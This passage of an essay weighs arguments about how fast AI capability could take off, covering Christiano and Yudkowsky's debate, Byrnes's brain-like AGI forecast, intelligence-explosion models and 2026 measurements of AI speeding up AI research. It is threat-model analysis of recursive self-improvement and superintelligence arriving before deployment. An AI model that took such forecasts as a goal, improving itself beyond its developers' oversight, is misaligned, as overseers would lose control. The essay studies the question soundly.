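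Ngo's first question is more useful when rephrased as why chimpanzees have so little culture. He put 45% probability on the explanation that best fits Christiano's argument, that evolution did not directly select for cultural skills. Language, for example, helps only if somebody else understands it, and listeners need some reason to trust the speaker. He put 40% on culture not being worth much until a species has other skills, and 15% on culture being too complex for chimpanzees to acquire. If either of these last two explanations is right, culture could take off suddenly even if evolution had been selecting for cultural skills throughout.

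The 40% has some mathematical basis. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations. That is ten generations at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. A species whose memory and attention improve steadily could therefore gain culture rather abruptly. I think this is a better argument for a threshold than the small number of genes, because it doesn't depend on what evolution was rewarding. But engineers can already copy a trained network without errors, so AI may not have to cross this threshold.

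Ngo's second question is about oversights. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized a simple version of them in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. A commenter on the essay called it "kind of wild" to expect more discontinuity the worse people are at optimizing. Ngo responded that Christiano's own argument has this form, because Christiano attributes the jump in human evolution to evolution's shortsightedness.

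Ngo adds that developers don't design a network's abilities directly. They choose a training task and hope that the skills it produces carry over to other tasks, as GPT-3's did. If the task isn't quite what they want, being clear about the goal helps them less than Christiano assumes. An insight that makes computation more effective causes a bigger jump the later somebody finds it. If insight can instead substitute for computation, steady growth in computing power smooths out the gaps between insights.

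Ngo found Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and said that writing the essay had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. That seems right, because the human case shows that a jump in general ability is possible, but we don't know whether it came from the nature of intelligence or from the way evolution works.

### Can an AI be 95% general?

Yudkowsky's view requires that an AI with most of the parts of a general intelligence be much less capable than one with all of them. He notes that an earlier AI could have nineteen of the twenty insights behind a later one without having 95% of its ability. A reader of the 2021 conversations illustrated this with a steam locomotive. Without a vital valve, the locomotive moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps one kilometer an hour. With the valve installed, it accelerates to a hundred. In this analogy, Christiano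 asks when the locomotive will travel at twenty, and on Yudkowsky's view it does so only while accelerating to a hundred.

Another reader replied that removing a part from a finished locomotive tells us little about how people came to build locomotives. The history supports this. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen's better engine was pumping water out of mines from 1712. Both wasted most of their fuel. No steam engine could move its own weight until Cugnot's wagon in 1769, the same year James Watt patented his much more efficient design. Early engines lacked important ideas but were still useful, because mine owners needed pumps and could put up with bad ones.

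A system that is "95% complete" may work partly or not at all. Suppose an engine has twenty parts, and its power is the product of how well each part works. If nineteen parts are perfect and the twentieth is missing, the engine has no power, but if the twentieth works a tenth as well as it should, the engine has a tenth of its full power. Steam power developed gradually because inventors could make crude versions of every part. An AI could likewise be partly general if crude versions of reasoning, memory and planning can work together.

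Ngo points out that an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, whereas an AI can be valuable while humans do the parts of a job it can't. Language models have been useful in this way for years, despite large gaps in their abilities. So the strict version of the threshold argument, in which partial intelligence is worthless, looks wrong.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's view also answered with an analogy to nuclear weapons. The first atomic bombs were weak compared with later ones, but they could still destroy a city. Likewise, the first AGI might be far weaker than its successors and still be overwhelming. How powerful the first working version is depends on the technology. A bad steam pump, unlike an early atomic bomb, was not dangerous to anyone outside the mine.

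Byrnes's argument avoids part of this dispute because he does not regard language models as incomplete versions of the AI he fears. In February 2026, an interviewer compared language models to airplanes and the later AI to rockets, and Byrnes thought it was a good analogy. He said that a better heat tile for a rocket does nothing for an airplane, so people who follow airplanes would not notice the progress.

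### A simple method that nobody has found

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a future paradigm called "brain-like AGI", an AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does. Byrnes thinks most of the brain's power comes from the cortex, its folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of neurons, and he believes it starts out more or less random and learns everything by much the same method. The instructions for building a brain also must fit in a fairly small genome. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" for researchers to find. Dozens of theories describe what the layers do, but they contradict one another, and none has led to a program that does what the cortex does.

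Byrnes's strongest evidence is that people invented farming, science and spacecraft with one brain design, which nobody modified for each job. People can also get better at piloting a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practicing for a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to adapt AGI to each new field, whereas economists usually expect people to do a lot of this work and many AI researchers expect other AI systems to do it. An AGI would learn to run a restaurant as a new owner does, without training on other restaurants' emails or practicing in a simulated restaurant.

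This disagreement with other researchers matters for takeoff speed. If each field needs its own development work, AI's abilities will spread through the economy one field at a time. If one design can learn any field by itself, it could become good at all of them at about the same time.

Several readers doubted that the method is still unknown. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". This reader argued that language models also rest on a simple design, and that people may fail to recognize it as the simple core because it doesn't impress them enough. Another reader, who had worked on models of the deeper parts of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a language model does and that the missing pieces lie elsewhere. If so, developers could add those pieces to a language model without starting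 again, and progress would be much less sudden.

### Why early versions would look useless

Christiano expects new technologies to be somewhat useful before they overtake the old ones, so people would have some warning. Byrnes bases his answer on how the two kinds of AI learn.

Language models begin by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly because the text already contains the results of human thought. But Byrnes thinks this imitation also keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge.

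A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. She does not start repeating it whenever the subject comes up. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language with grammar of its own, although nobody around them had one to teach. Byrnes contrasts them with a language model trained without any grammatical text, which he says would never produce grammatical language. (A reader replied with *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, in which Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) had small networks cooperate in a simulated world. The networks invented signals with consistent meanings, though that is a long way from a human language.)

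A system that can't learn by imitating humans has to start from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and it can't do much that anyone would pay for while it learns. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come before such a system can use language and do intellectual work. After that, he thinks it will need little more than extra training and a few improvements to pass the best humans. He also thinks anything that could have stopped it short of superintelligence would have stopped it earlier.

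Early versions would look even worse next to language models. A new kind of AI that wrote as well as an average student would have been astonishing in 2015, but today it would be worse than a free chatbot. Byrnes therefore expects the new AI to attract little attention or money until it does something that language models can't, though it might have a few enthusiasts and some profitable uses in robotics before then.

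In the crossover calculation, the amount of warning depends on how good the new kind of AI is when people notice it, and Byrnes says they will notice it very late. Christiano's assumption that people invest early also fails, because the improving curve that researchers could show investors would consist of bad results on tasks that other AI already does well.

Specialists would have more warning, since they could see the system learning. But they would need a way to tell a bad system that is about to become very good from one that will stay bad, which has been much more common in the history of AI.

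### Thirty person-years

Byrnes guesses that the last stage, from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence, will require 0 to 30 person-years of research and take between zero and two years. Fifteen people working for two years would supply the thirty person-years. At the low end, a single training run produces both the first impressive AI and superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

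He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters in which language models lead to superintelligence. Both forecasts have a fast takeoff, but for opposite reasons. By his account, covering the same range of ability in *AI 2027* takes millions of person-years of research.

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of progress is effort divided by recalcitrance, or how hard further progress is. If the remaining work is three million person-years, finishing it in two years takes the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers, far more than any company employs, so AI has to supply most of the effort. If the remaining work is thirty person-years, a small laboratory can finish it in two years without help from AI. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be that low, at least between the first impressive results and superintelligence.

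So his argument does not depend on AI improving itself. He expects that it could, and that this might shorten the last stage further, but he thinks Yudkowsky overemphasizes it. In his view, an AI that is excellent at AI research would already be excellent at most other things, and the important transition would be over.

The system could be far more capable than a human for fairly ordinary reasons. Developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in gossip, and let copies share what they learn. Byrnes pictures a million fast copies of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann. They would not know everything at first. If they had never encountered cryptocurrency, they might need a day to study it, but at their speed a day would amount to months or years of thinking.

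If he is right about how little computing power they need, it would hardly hold them back. He expects training from scratch to take about a thousandth of the computation that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is around 2 × 10²². Ten specialized chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in a little over three weeks, close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, fifteen times as much as his estimate implies, and its price in 2025 at about $200,000, which many universities and small companies could pay.

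Another commenter objected that counting operations makes today's chips look closer to the brain than they are, because the brain is much better at moving information between its parts. The commenter cited an estimate that matching the brain would take thousands of processors, but it came from a language model and the commenter had not checked it. The objection is still reasonable, because nobody knows how much computation an undiscovered method would need.

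Low cost also removes one of the usual reasons for selling an early version. Language model companies need revenue to buy more chips, but a team with ten chips doesn't. Its engineers could spend their time on the many easy improvements still left to make. Byrnes mainly expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has released the new AI, possibly while its developers are still testing it. He rejects Christiano's forecast that world output will first double over four years.

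### What might slow it down

Byrnes argues that a smooth takeoff would require an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers do get stuck, he expects them to find help in about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which will be much easier to use once somebody understands the brain's general plan.

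In the longest reply to his post, a commenter called Ryan offered a candidate. Ryan expects the first working version to need perhaps a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, but to be better than people at some tasks already. Improving the method until it matched the brain's efficiency would take a while. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor, somebody with a large data center should be able to train a system that does big parts of AI research.

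Ryan also thinks a simple core does not mean a short development. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching their present level took many years of research. In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post saying that the usual story of language models improving through a long series of small advances is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the story is true, he thinks it is because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and brain-like AI would not.

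Ryan and Byrnes also disagree about imitation. Ryan sees no reason why developers couldn't train an early brain-like system partly on human text, making it useful sooner and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes replied that a module that made a person reflexively repeat whatever someone else said would hinder that person's understanding. Ryan doubts that imitation hinders language models in this way, since training on one kind of text makes them better at others. Go provides some evidence for each view, since the original AlphaGo became very strong after learning first from human games, but AlphaGo Zero became stronger without them.

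Ryan also used Go to estimate how much computation such gains require. AlphaZero gained the equivalent of roughly two to four standard deviations of human skill from each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, going from two standard deviations above the average, a good player, to 7.5, far beyond the best human, would take about 30 to 300 times more computation. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of the best humans, so the same gap would take about 38,000 times more.

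Whether this would slow a company down depends on how much computing power its first good system uses. If that system runs on ten chips, 38,000 times as many is 380,000 chips, about what one of the largest data centers now holds. A company could make the whole jump as soon as it decided to. If the first good system already fills a data center, a company that triples its computing power every year would need nearly ten years to do the same, not counting improvements in the method. Ryan accepts that progress could be faster if large data centers built for language models were available. The amount of computation the first version needs may therefore matter more than how simple the method is.

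Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, the brain's method should consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, build a moderately intelligent AI, and then need years to find the rest. They might get an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker. The commenter admitted that a single innovation could still account for most of the benefit.

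A reply to the argument from evolution returned to the steam engine. People developed it through cruder machines that worked, but someone who took a modern engine apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. This is a good reply, but only if they really are copying a brain. Researchers who experiment with their own designs would tend to keep whatever works best so far, much as evolution does.

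Byrnes also replied that the new AI will do nothing impressive until most of the essential parts are in place. The commenter asked why most of the work should come before that point rather than after. Byrnes argued that imitation would not help, but he did not show that the remaining parts would be easy to find. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years is best read as a guess from someone who has studied the brain for years.

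### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano would say that if a much better paradigm existed, somebody would already have found it, given the money to be made. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the study of cause and effect in statistics, which was confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

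Byrnes's best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Proving it would bring a $1 million prize and lasting fame, but as of June 2025 nobody had done so. He imagined a critic saying that companies would have solved it if they had spent billions of dollars on it, as they had on AI, and he answered, "Maybe! But not necessarily."

The proof came in November 2026, with AI. Byrnes's narrow point still holds, because the problem stayed open for more than a century and a half despite the rewards. But the outcome supports his imagined critic more than it supports him, because companies did spend enormous sums, on AI in general if not on this problem, and the proof followed within a year and a half of his post. People's past failure to find an idea is now weaker evidence that it will stay undiscovered.

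If AI can help find a proof that eluded mathematicians for so long, it might also help find a simple method of learning, which could bring Byrnes's new paradigm closer. But then the companies with the best AI would be more likely to discover it than an obscure team with ten chips, and those companies would already have powerful systems in use. Byrnes expected language models to help with the search only as a research tool, like a search engine or a library of code, a comparison that is much harder to defend now.

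He also replied that even if language models find the new paradigm by themselves, the period after the discovery is still the one that worries him. That is consistent, but it makes the takeoff somewhat less surprising, because an AI making a major discovery about AI would be at least one visible precursor.

### How far language models can go

Byrnes's forecast also depends on language models never becoming superintelligent, which he states as a belief in his post but doesn't argue for. His test of a real AGI was whether it could start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

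By February 2026 he had softened a little. He told the interviewer that he should not have said language models would "plateau", since they might keep improving at many things without ever matching the brain at others. He supposed that their abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to predict them. He attributed their success on Olympiad mathematics to the tens of thousands of similar problems, with solutions, in their training data. That explanation does not extend easily to the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there was no published proof to imitate, though the new one may still combine known techniques.

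Humans invented language, mathematics and science without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes also doubts that millions of language models in a sealed building could do the same over thousands of years, because they can't keep adding reliable new knowledge to their networks. He accepts that a model might reach one new mathematical concept from what people already know, but he doesn't think it could spend months exploring that concept and then build further concepts on it.

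He has some evidence that their ability comes mostly from imitation. One paper he cited found that after reinforcement learning, a model's first answer was usually one it would have found within a thousand attempts before that training. Picking one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, far less than pretraining supplies. But that result concerns particular models and methods, and a system that repeats such training many times may end up much more different from the original model.

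A reader of the interview pointed out that people don't carry knowledge across millennia in a single brain either, since each generation teaches the next. Similarly, a million copies of one model could work for a week, and the company could train the next model on what they learned. Byrnes thought the models would get worse over time, because they would train on their own mistakes and become more confident in them. But the reader's proposal included experiments and human review to catch the mistakes, which seems enough to make the outcome uncertain. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof before anyone trains a model on it.

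A single theorem doesn't refute Byrnes, since he never said that language models could prove nothing new. A group of models that spent years developing a field from their own concepts would refute him. Still, the proof makes it less likely that language models will stop improving as early as his scenario requires.

Progress in language models affects his forecast in two opposite ways. He starts counting research effort when the new AI first does something that language models can't. As language models improve, that point comes later, which makes his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years easier to believe. But better language models also change the world more before the new AI appears. If they were already running companies and doing most scientific research by then, the takeoff would be soft by the definition used here, even if fifteen people finished the remaining work in two years.

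## AI that speeds up AI research

Byrnes expects an abrupt takeoff even if AI never does AI research. Most other forecasts of very fast progress depend on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next. This is Good's old argument for an intelligence explosion.

Martin accepts the argument that growth would be very fast if AI surpassed people at everything relevant, but thinks it leaves open the main question of whether progress would speed up steadily or suddenly. Progress is slower today, so it has to speed up at some point before then. It could do so steadily, since an AI that does a little of the research makes the research a little faster. A sudden jump would require self-improvement to go abruptly from impossible to possible, and Martin says this claim needs its own argument.

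In a similar exchange between readers of *Takeoff speeds*, one felt that self-improvement should at least change the shape of the curve, because it would be strange if its benefits exactly matched an existing trend. Another asked where the change would come from, since by the time an AI can decide to design better chips for itself, people will already be improving those chips as hard as they can, with help from slightly less general AI.

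### When AI becomes as fast as its developers

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano argues that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If an AI can double its own ability in ten seconds, doubling should once have taken it a year, and it would have overtaken people then.

He later estimated that people working alone double the efficiency of AI roughly once a year, and that progress will be perhaps twice as fast when AI does most of the work. The next doubling would then take six months and the one after that about three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, an endless series of doublings would fit into two years (12 + 6 + 3 + … months), which would be hyperbolic growth.

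The same reasoning gives an idea of how much warning there would be. Suppose an AI working alone would need eight years to double its ability, while its developers would need one. At first, the AI adds an eighth to the speed of progress. Each time its ability doubles, the time it would need alone halves, so its contribution rises to a quarter, a half, and then as much as the developers'. With the developers and the AI both working, it reaches that point in a little over two years. The formula predicts infinite ability one year later.

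Yudkowsky asked what happens if AI speeds up every part of research except the approval of papers by journal editors. Christiano answered that he was counting the output of the whole field, including the effect of any bottlenecks. If human gatekeepers always hold the field back, his prediction of a doubling will be wrong.

Yudkowsky also asked exactly when our ancestors' intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano thinks culture overtook biological evolution at roughly the time the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky disagrees, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure this.

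Christiano's argument works if AI gradually goes from doing research more slowly than people to doing it faster. He granted that there are models in which AI goes quickly from much slower than people to much faster, but said he wanted to see one from Yudkowsky.

### The nuclear pile

Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that simple models of feedback do not work like that, and that a nuclear fission pile behaves completely differently depending on whether its multiplication factor is 0.999 or 1.001.

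In a nuclear pile, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous one. The pile is *critical* when this factor is exactly one. At 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 370 after a thousand generations and to practically none after ten thousand. At 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 after a thousand generations and about 22 million after ten thousand.

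An AI would be below the threshold if each improvement it made led, on average, to less than one further improvement of the same size. Yudkowsky (2013) had already posed this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. In 2021 he expected mediocre self-improvement to come about a month, or possibly an hour, before great self-improvement. People took 10,000 years, a very short time on the scale of evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI.

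The comparison shows that a tiny difference in feedback can completely change where a process ends up. It is less convincing as an argument for suddenness, because the two piles look similar for a while. After a hundred generations, the thousand neutrons have become 905 in one pile and 1,105 in the other.

A nuclear pile below the threshold can also multiply neutrons supplied from outside. If each neutron produces *k* more on average, each one supplied leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). That total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. In AI research, people's work is the outside supply. If AI's feedback rose slowly from 0.5 towards one, people's efforts would yield twice as much progress at first, then ten times as much, before AI could sustain progress without them.

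Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and worked out in advance which layer would make the pile critical. When they ran it in December 1942, the neutron multiplication factor reached about 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for a person to shut the pile down.

But the reaction grew slowly only because a small share of the neutrons come out several seconds late. At a factor of about 1.01, it could have grown without those late neutrons, and far too fast for anybody to react. Long training runs and experiments might delay AI's feedback in a similar way, but again only up to a point. The pile therefore gives some support to both men's views, but it doesn't show how long AI will spend between a factor of 0.5 and a factor of one, which is what they disagree about.

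### An equation without a break

One reader complained that Christiano seemed to insist on continuous changes and Yudkowsky on discrete events, as if the two were incompatible. When we heat water steadily, for example, its temperature rises until it boils, and then the same steady heating turns it into steam.

The reader suggested a simple model:

dQ/dt = h + fQ

Here Q is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and f is the strength of the feedback from AI's own work. If Q starts at zero, the solution is Q = (h/f)(e^(ft) − 1).

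Suppose people add five points a year and f is 0.1. After one year Q is 5.3, compared with 5 from people alone, so growth looks linear. After about seven years Q is 50, and AI contributes as much as people do. After about fourteen years Q is 150 and growth looks exponential, at 20 points a year, with three quarters of that coming from AI.

The speed of progress in this history is h·e^(ft), which doubles about every seven years from the first day onwards. By the definition used here, there is a single growth mode because one rule produced the whole curve, even though the graph might look like a linear period followed by an exponential one.

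Christiano agreed that this was the right kind of model and blamed himself for not bringing one up. He thought it ended in exponential growth because of an implausible assumption about the feedback, and said his own models usually go from exponential to hyperbolic growth. We can make the growth end hyperbolically by replacing fQ with fQ². If f is now 0.002, AI again matches people when Q is 50, after nearly eight years. Q becomes infinite after nearly sixteen years, exactly twice as long, and its curve has no kink.

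The model has a break only if we assume one. If AI is no help until Q reaches 50, and the original feedback then switches on, progress stays at five points a year for ten years, immediately doubles to ten, and accelerates from there. This is the sudden change from impossible to possible that Martin says somebody would have to argue for. The previous section's arguments about missing parts and cores of generality are attempts to do that.

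### Better software on the same chips

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study a narrower case, in which AI can do every part of AI research but the supply of chips stops growing. They ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, a scenario they call a *software intelligence explosion*.

Progress would probably start fast, because training an AI takes far more computation than running a copy of it. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Davidson's earlier work. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, one doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling will be a hundred times harder by the time AGI arrives, so it would take four million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power that trained the AGI could then run about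 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. They would complete the doubling in about two weeks, which he rounds up to a month.

The first such systems might be much less efficient than that. Eth and Davidson point out that an AI might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Still, they guess that soon after full automation, software efficiency would double every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote.

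After that, each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but the easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more work than the last. If a single AI writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, the chips can run two AIs after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings instead take three papers and four and a half, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months.

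Eth and Davidson summarize the balance in one number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each software doubling requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, which halves the time the work takes, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

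If the first doubling takes a month, the model gives these results:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in days | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 30, 61, 122, 243 | 13 times better |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 41, 55, 74 | 46 times better |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 4,096 times better |
| 2 | 0.71 | 30, 22, 15, 11 | infinite after 3.4 months |

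Physical limits would stop the last one, and *r* would have to fall towards zero as software approached those limits. Even a fizzle could bring a remarkable year. Eth and Davidson think that if *r* were 0.7, a year's progress would be roughly like that of recent years, but it would start from AI that can already do all AI research.

In this model, *r* = 1 is a critical point, much like the one in a nuclear pile. After three months, software is seven times better if *r* is 0.9 and nine times better if *r* is 1.1. After a year, it is about 430 times better in the first case and about two million times better in the second. Somebody measuring progress in the first few months could easily be unsure whether *r* was above or below 1.

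### Estimates of *r*, and what might lower it

We can estimate *r* before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The research group Epoch used this method for several fields. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It estimated 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of solving planning problems) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's rough calculation for algorithms in general gives about 4, since efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%.

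They then raise these figures to a best guess of 1 to 4, because the figures leave out new abilities and the gains from improving a model after its main training. But researchers made this progress while their computers were rapidly improving, and the progress might have depended on that improvement. More chips allow more experiments, and each new scale of computing may bring its own easy discoveries. They therefore lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of chips.

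The critical value is in the middle of that range. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely", which seems fair, but the data don't strongly favor one. The answer depends mostly on the correction for fixed computing power, for which they have the least evidence.

Bottlenecks can be severe even with unlimited researchers. Davidson's earlier model used a standard economic formula in which one parameter controls how easily one input can replace another, and set that parameter to −0.5. At that value, if two inputs are equally important, a thousandfold increase in one while the other stays fixed raises output only 3.8 times, and no increase could raise it more than four times. If researchers and computing power combine like this, 100 million AIs on a fixed number of chips would mostly be waiting for experiments. The full forecast still usually ended in an explosion,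 but it also included growth in computing power.

Eth and Davidson think AI could get around some of this. More efficient software lets each experiment use less computation. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AIs doing research could also plan experiments better and stop them as soon as the result was clear.

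Training time is the other limit. If every new generation needs months of training, a doubling every few days is impossible unless developers find ways to improve a system without retraining it. Developers could also use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, they can train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson therefore expect this limit to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. But a laboratory that uses gains to shorten training has less left to improve each generation, so shortening training probably lowers *r* as well.

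None of this requires a sudden jump in ability, as they themselves stress, but it does involve a new rule for how research effort grows. Today it grows when companies hire people and buy chips, whereas after full automation it would grow because the software had improved. That is a new growth mode by the definition used here, but if AI takes over the work bit by bit, the new rule arrives gradually, as Hanson thought industry did.

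### More code and faster progress

AI companies have published many figures in 2026 on how much AI helps them. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products, up from a few percent in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Anthropic took this as a sign that AI might soon advance without human involvement.

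Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to estimate how much more progress researchers make when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, the usual economic formula implies that their output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's result barely depends on whether code can replace other work, and stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code can't replace other work, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made coding over twenty times faster for the total amount of code to rise eightfold. A smaller speedup is enough if it can, because researchers will have spent more time coding.

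The quality of the code matters more. In an experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is that much wordier, the increase in researchers' output drops to about a factor of two. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. For example, Kwa's colleagues have redone all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa settles on a factor of about 2.5.

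Research also needs computing power, which AI coding tools don't supply. On one estimate that Kwa uses, the speed of progress rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' output. A 2.5-fold increase in their output then speeds up AI progress by about 1.7 times, and doubling it would take a 3.5-fold increase. Anthropic itself said in April that the effect was "well short of" a lasting doubling, and that it came more from engineering than from research judgment. So an eightfold rise in code may be worth less than a twofold rise in progress. (That is still a lot, and computing power is growing at the same time.)

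The power of 0.55 is one researcher's estimate, and the true effect could be smaller or larger. Asking people how much AI speeds up their work doesn't help much to settle this. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in output in March, but programmers in METR's early 2025 experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later survey by METR (2026) at least separates the speed of the work from its value to the team, which can differ because of work such as sanity checks.

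OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, the company's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its researchers did. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 working days for each day of human work. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had more computing power. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out a well-defined task that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

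In the same figures, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' work. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Counts of code and working hours mostly measure the first two.

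### Research without people

In July, METR (2026) tested what agents could do alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Making the training 1% faster takes about $2,500 of human labor. METR gave agents a recent record-holding program, which trains in about 86 seconds, and let some of them spend more than $10,000 on improving it. It then looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain, which it calls the *expenditure horizon*. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

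The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but $3,000 of human work buys an improvement of only a little over 1%. The agents found the kinds of improvement they were good at and then got stuck, so running them for longer did not help much. The models' developers have since released stronger ones, so the figures are probably out of date.

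A post called *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* objects to this sort of evidence in general. A company that wants to speed up its research would first automate the tasks that take up researchers' time and are easy to train an AI on. Its research could get much faster this way while its AI was still bad at doing research on its own. This is a good point, and METR accepts that people and agents working together may do much better than either alone. But it applies to the period before full automation, because what agents can do alone is the right thing to measure for a loop that runs without people.

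METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public data up to August and found that discovery had sped up sharply for software security flaws and somewhat for mathematical results. It had not sped up dramatically for optimizations, the closest of the three to making AI more efficient, though companies may be keeping their best optimizations secret.

When AI progress accelerates, AI research by AI may not be the cause. The forum commenter matheus popst notes that one index of AI ability began rising faster at least 18 months before coding tools helped researchers much. The commenter suspects the cause was companies scaling up new training methods from a very low base, which would give only a temporary boost.

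### Telling a gradual rise from a threshold

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* says that automating AI engineering could be hugely important without changing the dynamics of the field, or could start something altogether new, and that we don't know which will happen. The 2026 figures are evidence against the extreme view that AI gives no real help with research until it can do all of it. If AI has already made progress at the laboratories 1.5 or 1.7 times faster, with people still making the main decisions, then AI that is mediocre at improving itself has arrived more than a month before AI that is great at it.

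They are much less informative about the last stage. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast, the same formula as for the pile. It goes twice as fast at 50%, five times at 80%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. If AI's share grew from zero by ten points every year, research would take five years to double in speed, and nearly all of the acceleration would come in the last year or two. We should expect modest effects today if AI is early on such a path, and also if its share gets stuck at 60%.

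The strongest sign of a gradual rise would be repeated measurements showing that AI had made overall progress, at a fixed amount of computing power, two, then four, then eight times faster over several years while people were still involved. METR's horizon should rise gradually too, from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands and then millions. Once agents give better value than people at any budget, the horizon no longer exists, and METR says that by many definitions AI research would then be automated.

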